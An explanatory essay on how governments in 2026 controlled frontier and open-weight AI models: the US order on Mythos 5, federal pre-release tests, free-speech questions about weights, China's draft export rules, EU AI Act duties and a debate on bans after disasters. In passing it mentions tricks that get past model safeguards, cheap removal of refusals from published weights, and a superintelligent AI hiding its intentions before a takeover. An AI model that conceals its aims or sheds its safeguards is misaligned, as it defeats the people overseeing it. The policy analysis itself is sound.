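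On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, and about 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. He lifted the whole order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address" security risks. The company began restoring access the next day.

The order did not fit the reported problem well. An American criminal can also use a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, and a foreign intelligence service can use somebody else's identity. Barring foreigners makes more sense against espionage, but the order covered every country, while the regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

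It was also the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, or access to a hosted model as an export. BIS had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software on a remote server was not an export. If the new reading is right, the department could require licences for many ordinary online services.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for his evidence in a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. The comparison mattered because the order could delay foreigners only to the extent that the other models they could use were worse. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the same month. In British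 tests, its cyber skills were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models.

The government moved fast because it didn't need other departments' approval. Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters don't have to be approved by the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, S&P Global (2026) reports. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know the limit in advance.

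OpenAI accepted a softer form of control. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said it had shared their participation with the government. Dawn instead describes an agreement that the government would approve every customer. That would give the government more control than receiving a list, which doesn't let it choose who uses the model. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release.

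Some customers concluded that closed American models were unreliable, and the order gave businesses a new reason to keep a model that nobody could switch off. Dawn reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 per cent in January to 33 per cent in June. The order can't explain most of that fall, because it came in mid-June and cheaper Chinese models had been gaining users for months.

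### Federal tests and the debate over Chinese weights

The Trump administration's main plan for new models is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose early users. Kessler told Congress that companies that don't take part know that BIS has other "tools at our disposal". After what happened to Anthropic, a developer could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse.

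On 4 August, White House officials told the leading companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models, but reports differ on whose models are exempt. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) describes an exemption for Chinese models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes one for models from American companies. They could both be right if the exemption covers open-weight models generally. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders couldn't check which models were exempt.

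If the reports are right, the government will test models that a provider can withdraw after release but exempt open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. The exemption changes little for Chinese developers, because the United States can't make Moonshot hand over a model before release, and American testers can examine the weights afterwards. It matters more for American developers of open-weight models, because the government could test their models in time to prevent a mistaken release.

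The exemption came during a dispute about whether to restrict Chinese weights altogether. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shaken investors' confidence in the American lead, and some officials were considering limits on open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Technology companies objected to any restriction. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

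A ban could stop American companies from hosting or selling access to Chinese models, and the government could refuse to buy from companies that use them. But the ban could not stop foreigners from publishing more models, and, like any ban on open weights, it would leave existing copies in circulation.

Amodei has also proposed tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would slow Chinese developers without taking any model away from the public. They would also protect the lead of Anthropic and its American rivals, which is a reason to examine his arguments carefully but doesn't make them wrong.

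Mandatory tests would affect Chinese developers only indirectly. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host a powerful model until an approved body had tested it. Moonshot would then have a commercial reason to submit its models, since most customers can't run a model as large as K3 themselves. The rule wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing untested models.

### Are model weights speech?

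An American law against publishing weights would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because export rules required a licence to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. In 2000 another federal appeal court also held that source code was speech, in *Junger v. Daley*.

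Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), judges accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against a website that distributed it, because the order targeted the program's function.

Weights are a harder free-speech case than source code because nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and learn an idea from them, as a programmer can from code. However, researchers study weights to understand how models work, and a developer that publishes them is sharing a research result. No American appeals court has decided whether publishing a large AI model's weights is protected speech.

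Judges are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. The case suggests that a court might accept a ban in an extreme emergency, but that the ban may not keep the information secret for long.

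If weights count as speech, Americans who want to download K3 could also argue that a ban on Chinese weights violates their right to receive speech from abroad. The Supreme Court protected that right for political publications in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), even though the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights of their own.

A rule restricting model releases is most likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it applies only to models that have failed a test for a specific danger, sets a short deadline for the government's decision and allows an appeal to a judge. A rule requiring a licence for every model above a certain size would be easier to challenge, because size doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Because chips aren't speech, controls on them largely avoid this problem.

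### China's draft export rules

Reuters reported in the summer that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the Stanford researcher Graham Webster suggested watching whether developers that used to publish their best models start to keep them closed, and whether open models come with limits that the government required.

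On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. They gave the public until 15 November to comment. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights, if the model met any one of these criteria:

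- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the second criterion. A developer couldn't avoid the rules simply by making a smaller model, because a very good small model could still rank in the top ten. But because the ranking depends on what everyone else has released, a model could drop out of the top ten within months without becoming any less dangerous.

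The ministries propose to ban exports of AI that generates and disguises malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would require an export licence for AI that finds software vulnerabilities if it exceeds certain benchmarks. The biomedical part of the list would ban exports of gain-of-function techniques, which give germs new or stronger abilities.

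The draft also restricts model exports according to training data. Developers could not export models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class, and would need a licence to export those trained on "important data". A law firm's analysis, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), points out that these rules could apply even if the data never left China. One exception covers models in which important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of their training data, if they also meet several safety conditions.

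Whether a foreigner could use a restricted model would depend on how it reached them.

| Route to foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access, websites and apps | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |
| New open-weight releases | Automatic licence |
| Deployment on servers abroad | Licence, with an easier process for data centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves |

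Because the draft exempts hosted services, Chinese companies could still sell access worldwide. The draft would put more pressure on foreign cloud companies that host Chinese models, and on developers that want to publish. Officials describe the automatic licence as "immediate approval upon filing", according to Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). But the analyst Alex Colville said it was unclear what this would mean in practice, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

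Even an automatic licence would tell the ministry about each release, and officials could later make approval less automatic. Catherine Thorbecke makes this point in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply but is not doing so now. The easier process also applies only to restricted technologies, so a model that counted as a banned hacking tool would not qualify.

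### What happened after the proposal

The consultation closed on schedule, but the ministries don't seem to have adopted the rules by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes them as a proposal. However, one part, in force since 16 October, requires anyone who transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, or licenses it for use there, to register with the ministry first. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give a licence for model weights as an example.

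Companies changed their releases before the consultation ended. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Both of Webster's signs had appeared, but they don't prove the government was responsible. Alibaba had kept its flagship closed before, apparently for business reasons. Developers also had their own reasons to worry. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Tencent's chief AI scientist warned that models would soon be able to do real harm. The timing suggests the draft had some influence, though nobody outside the companies can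 say how much.

According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry says the draft is meant to prevent loss of control over technologies and their improper spread, and denies that it is aimed at any country. These security reasons fit the proposed ban on malicious code well, but they fit the top-ten criterion less well because it would also cover a model whose only strength was mathematics.

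### What China gains from openness

China has benefited from releasing model weights openly. Foreign developers build products on Chinese models, find their faults and recommend them to others. Free weights also push down the prices American companies can charge. When Moonshot released K3, investors began to question whether the billions going into American data centres would pay off.

Open weights also suit a country that is short of chips. A developer needs enormous computing power to host a model for users worldwide, but people who download a model supply their own. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that some American officials want to restrict, although companies such as Moonshot would have had other reasons to publish.

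The Chinese government also gains influence. It presents open AI as help for poorer countries, and businesses that depend on Chinese models have reason to care about Beijing's decisions. This influence comes more from future models than existing ones, because if China withheld the next version, its customers could keep using the last one while they looked for a replacement.

These benefits shrink as models become more dangerous. Hackers can use a published Chinese model against Chinese hospitals as easily as against American ones. Rivals can also use it to train their own models, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Kimi K2.5. The draft looks like an attempt to keep most of the benefits of openness while preparing to withhold a few models.

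### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act neither bans open weights nor requires a licence to publish them. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on developers, including foreign ones, that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk.

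The developer of such a model must test it (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to both open and closed models, though protection from theft serves no purpose once a developer has published the weights. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

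The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that hosts the model can comply by switching it off for European users. If the developer has released the weights, it can take down its own download page but can't delete the copies other people have made, so preventing harm depends almost entirely on how well it assesses the model before release. The developer does this assessment itself, under the Commission's supervision.

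People who modify a model usually take on few of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier normally counts as the developer of a new model only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer has to consider in advance how others are likely to modify the model.

The Act would be hardest to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes weights and does no business in Europe. It would be easier to enforce against companies that sell services there, such as Alibaba. The Act can lead American and Chinese companies to test their models better, but the EU can't stop them from publishing weights in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

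### Whether one country's controls can work alone

The United States can slow the arrival of dangerous open-weight models, mainly by controlling chips, but can't prevent it. It doesn't control whether Chinese developers publish their weights, and as long as the best open-weight models are Chinese, a ban on American ones would hardly change how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

China has more direct control over publication. Webster wrote in July that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open models. If Beijing stopped them from publishing their best work, open models would probably fall further behind the frontier, at least for a while. But other developers could replace them. Nvidia has formed a coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and other companies to build open frontier models, and it has the chips to do so. Chinese restrictions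 would make such a project more attractive.

Each government's controls would therefore work much better alongside the other's. Their interests already overlap somewhat. Both acted in 2026 because they feared AI that could attack computer systems. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Dawn that if models like Mythos are risky, China won't want them to be open either.

Both countries could start by agreeing not to let anyone publish weights that pass a defined danger level in hacking or biology. Publication is visible, so this agreement would be much easier to verify than a limit on training, which developers can do in secret. Each government could run a shared test on its own companies' models, including retrained versions, before release.

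Other countries would have to join, or developers could move to wherever publication was still legal. The two governments could encourage other countries to join by refusing chips and cloud services to companies that published models above the limit. American control of chips would help both governments do this.

China would also want something in return for giving up part of a successful strategy. More chips would be an obvious offer, but they would speed up development of the models that the agreement was meant to contain. Access to hosted American models, or a promise that no American company would publish such weights either, would be less risky.

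Trade disputes could undo all this. The United States and China both use export controls as bargaining tools and change them at short notice. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that in November, Beijing extended its suspension of controls on exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States by only two months. A limit on dangerous weights would be safer in a separate agreement that neither side could cancel over a tariff dispute.

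### Restriction after the first disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks governments will restrict open weights even if nobody campaigns for it. In his view, societies hate preparing for disasters and eagerly react once they happen, often too strongly. He cites the 11 September attacks and Covid-19. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and governments to panic and ban the models long before the internet collapses. He expects the same in biology. Most terrorists who have tried biological weapons have killed nobody, and he predicts that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an attack that kills two people instead of one would be enough to prompt a ban.

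He therefore advises people who worry about open weights to state their prediction honestly and do nothing more. A campaign now would use up all their political influence and still fail, because the supporters of openness are powerful and sincere. He also thinks those supporters might be right, and that the benefits of openness are large enough to let them try. He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready and so give no warning.

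Alexander himself raises the strongest counterargument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the first AI-assisted attack might not come until AI can help enough to make it catastrophic.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on speed. Going from twice as effective to about a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings. Suppose that attacks which people recognise as AI-assisted happen at random, at a constant average rate. The chance that none happens during those nine doublings is:

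exp(−attacks per year × years taken)

| Time for each doubling | Total time | No warning, if one attack a year on average | No warning, if one every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 1% | 22% |
| 4 months | 3 years | 5% | 37% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 47% | 78% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If AI tripled a rate of one attack every three years, the chances in the last column would fall to those in the column before it. That would make an attack without warning much less likely if progress is gradual, but would still leave about an even chance of no warning if effectiveness doubles every month. Real progress may also come in jumps. A single new model could overcome several obstacles at once, as Mythos Preview seemed to do with software exploits.

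He also expects hacking to provide the warning even if biology doesn't. This is more persuasive, because computer attacks happen every day and July's break-in at Hugging Face got governments' attention within weeks. But a government frightened by hacking might restrict only hacking. In August, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, the White House exempted open weights from its tests. Even a well-publicised attack may therefore not lead to the ban he predicts, although closed models carried out this one.

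How well a ban after a disaster would work depends on the models already in circulation. If the best of them only doubled attackers' effectiveness, a ban on new releases might keep the danger from getting much worse. Waiting for a disaster before banning releases is much more dangerous if the last model published is already close to enabling a catastrophe.

The events of 2026 also count against his view that governments won't act early. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over what their users might do, and China proposed its export rules before anyone had used AI to cause mass deaths. But the American order was hasty and badly designed, since it rested on no published criteria and cut off every user in the world for over two weeks. It was fairly easy to reverse, because Anthropic only had to switch the models back on.
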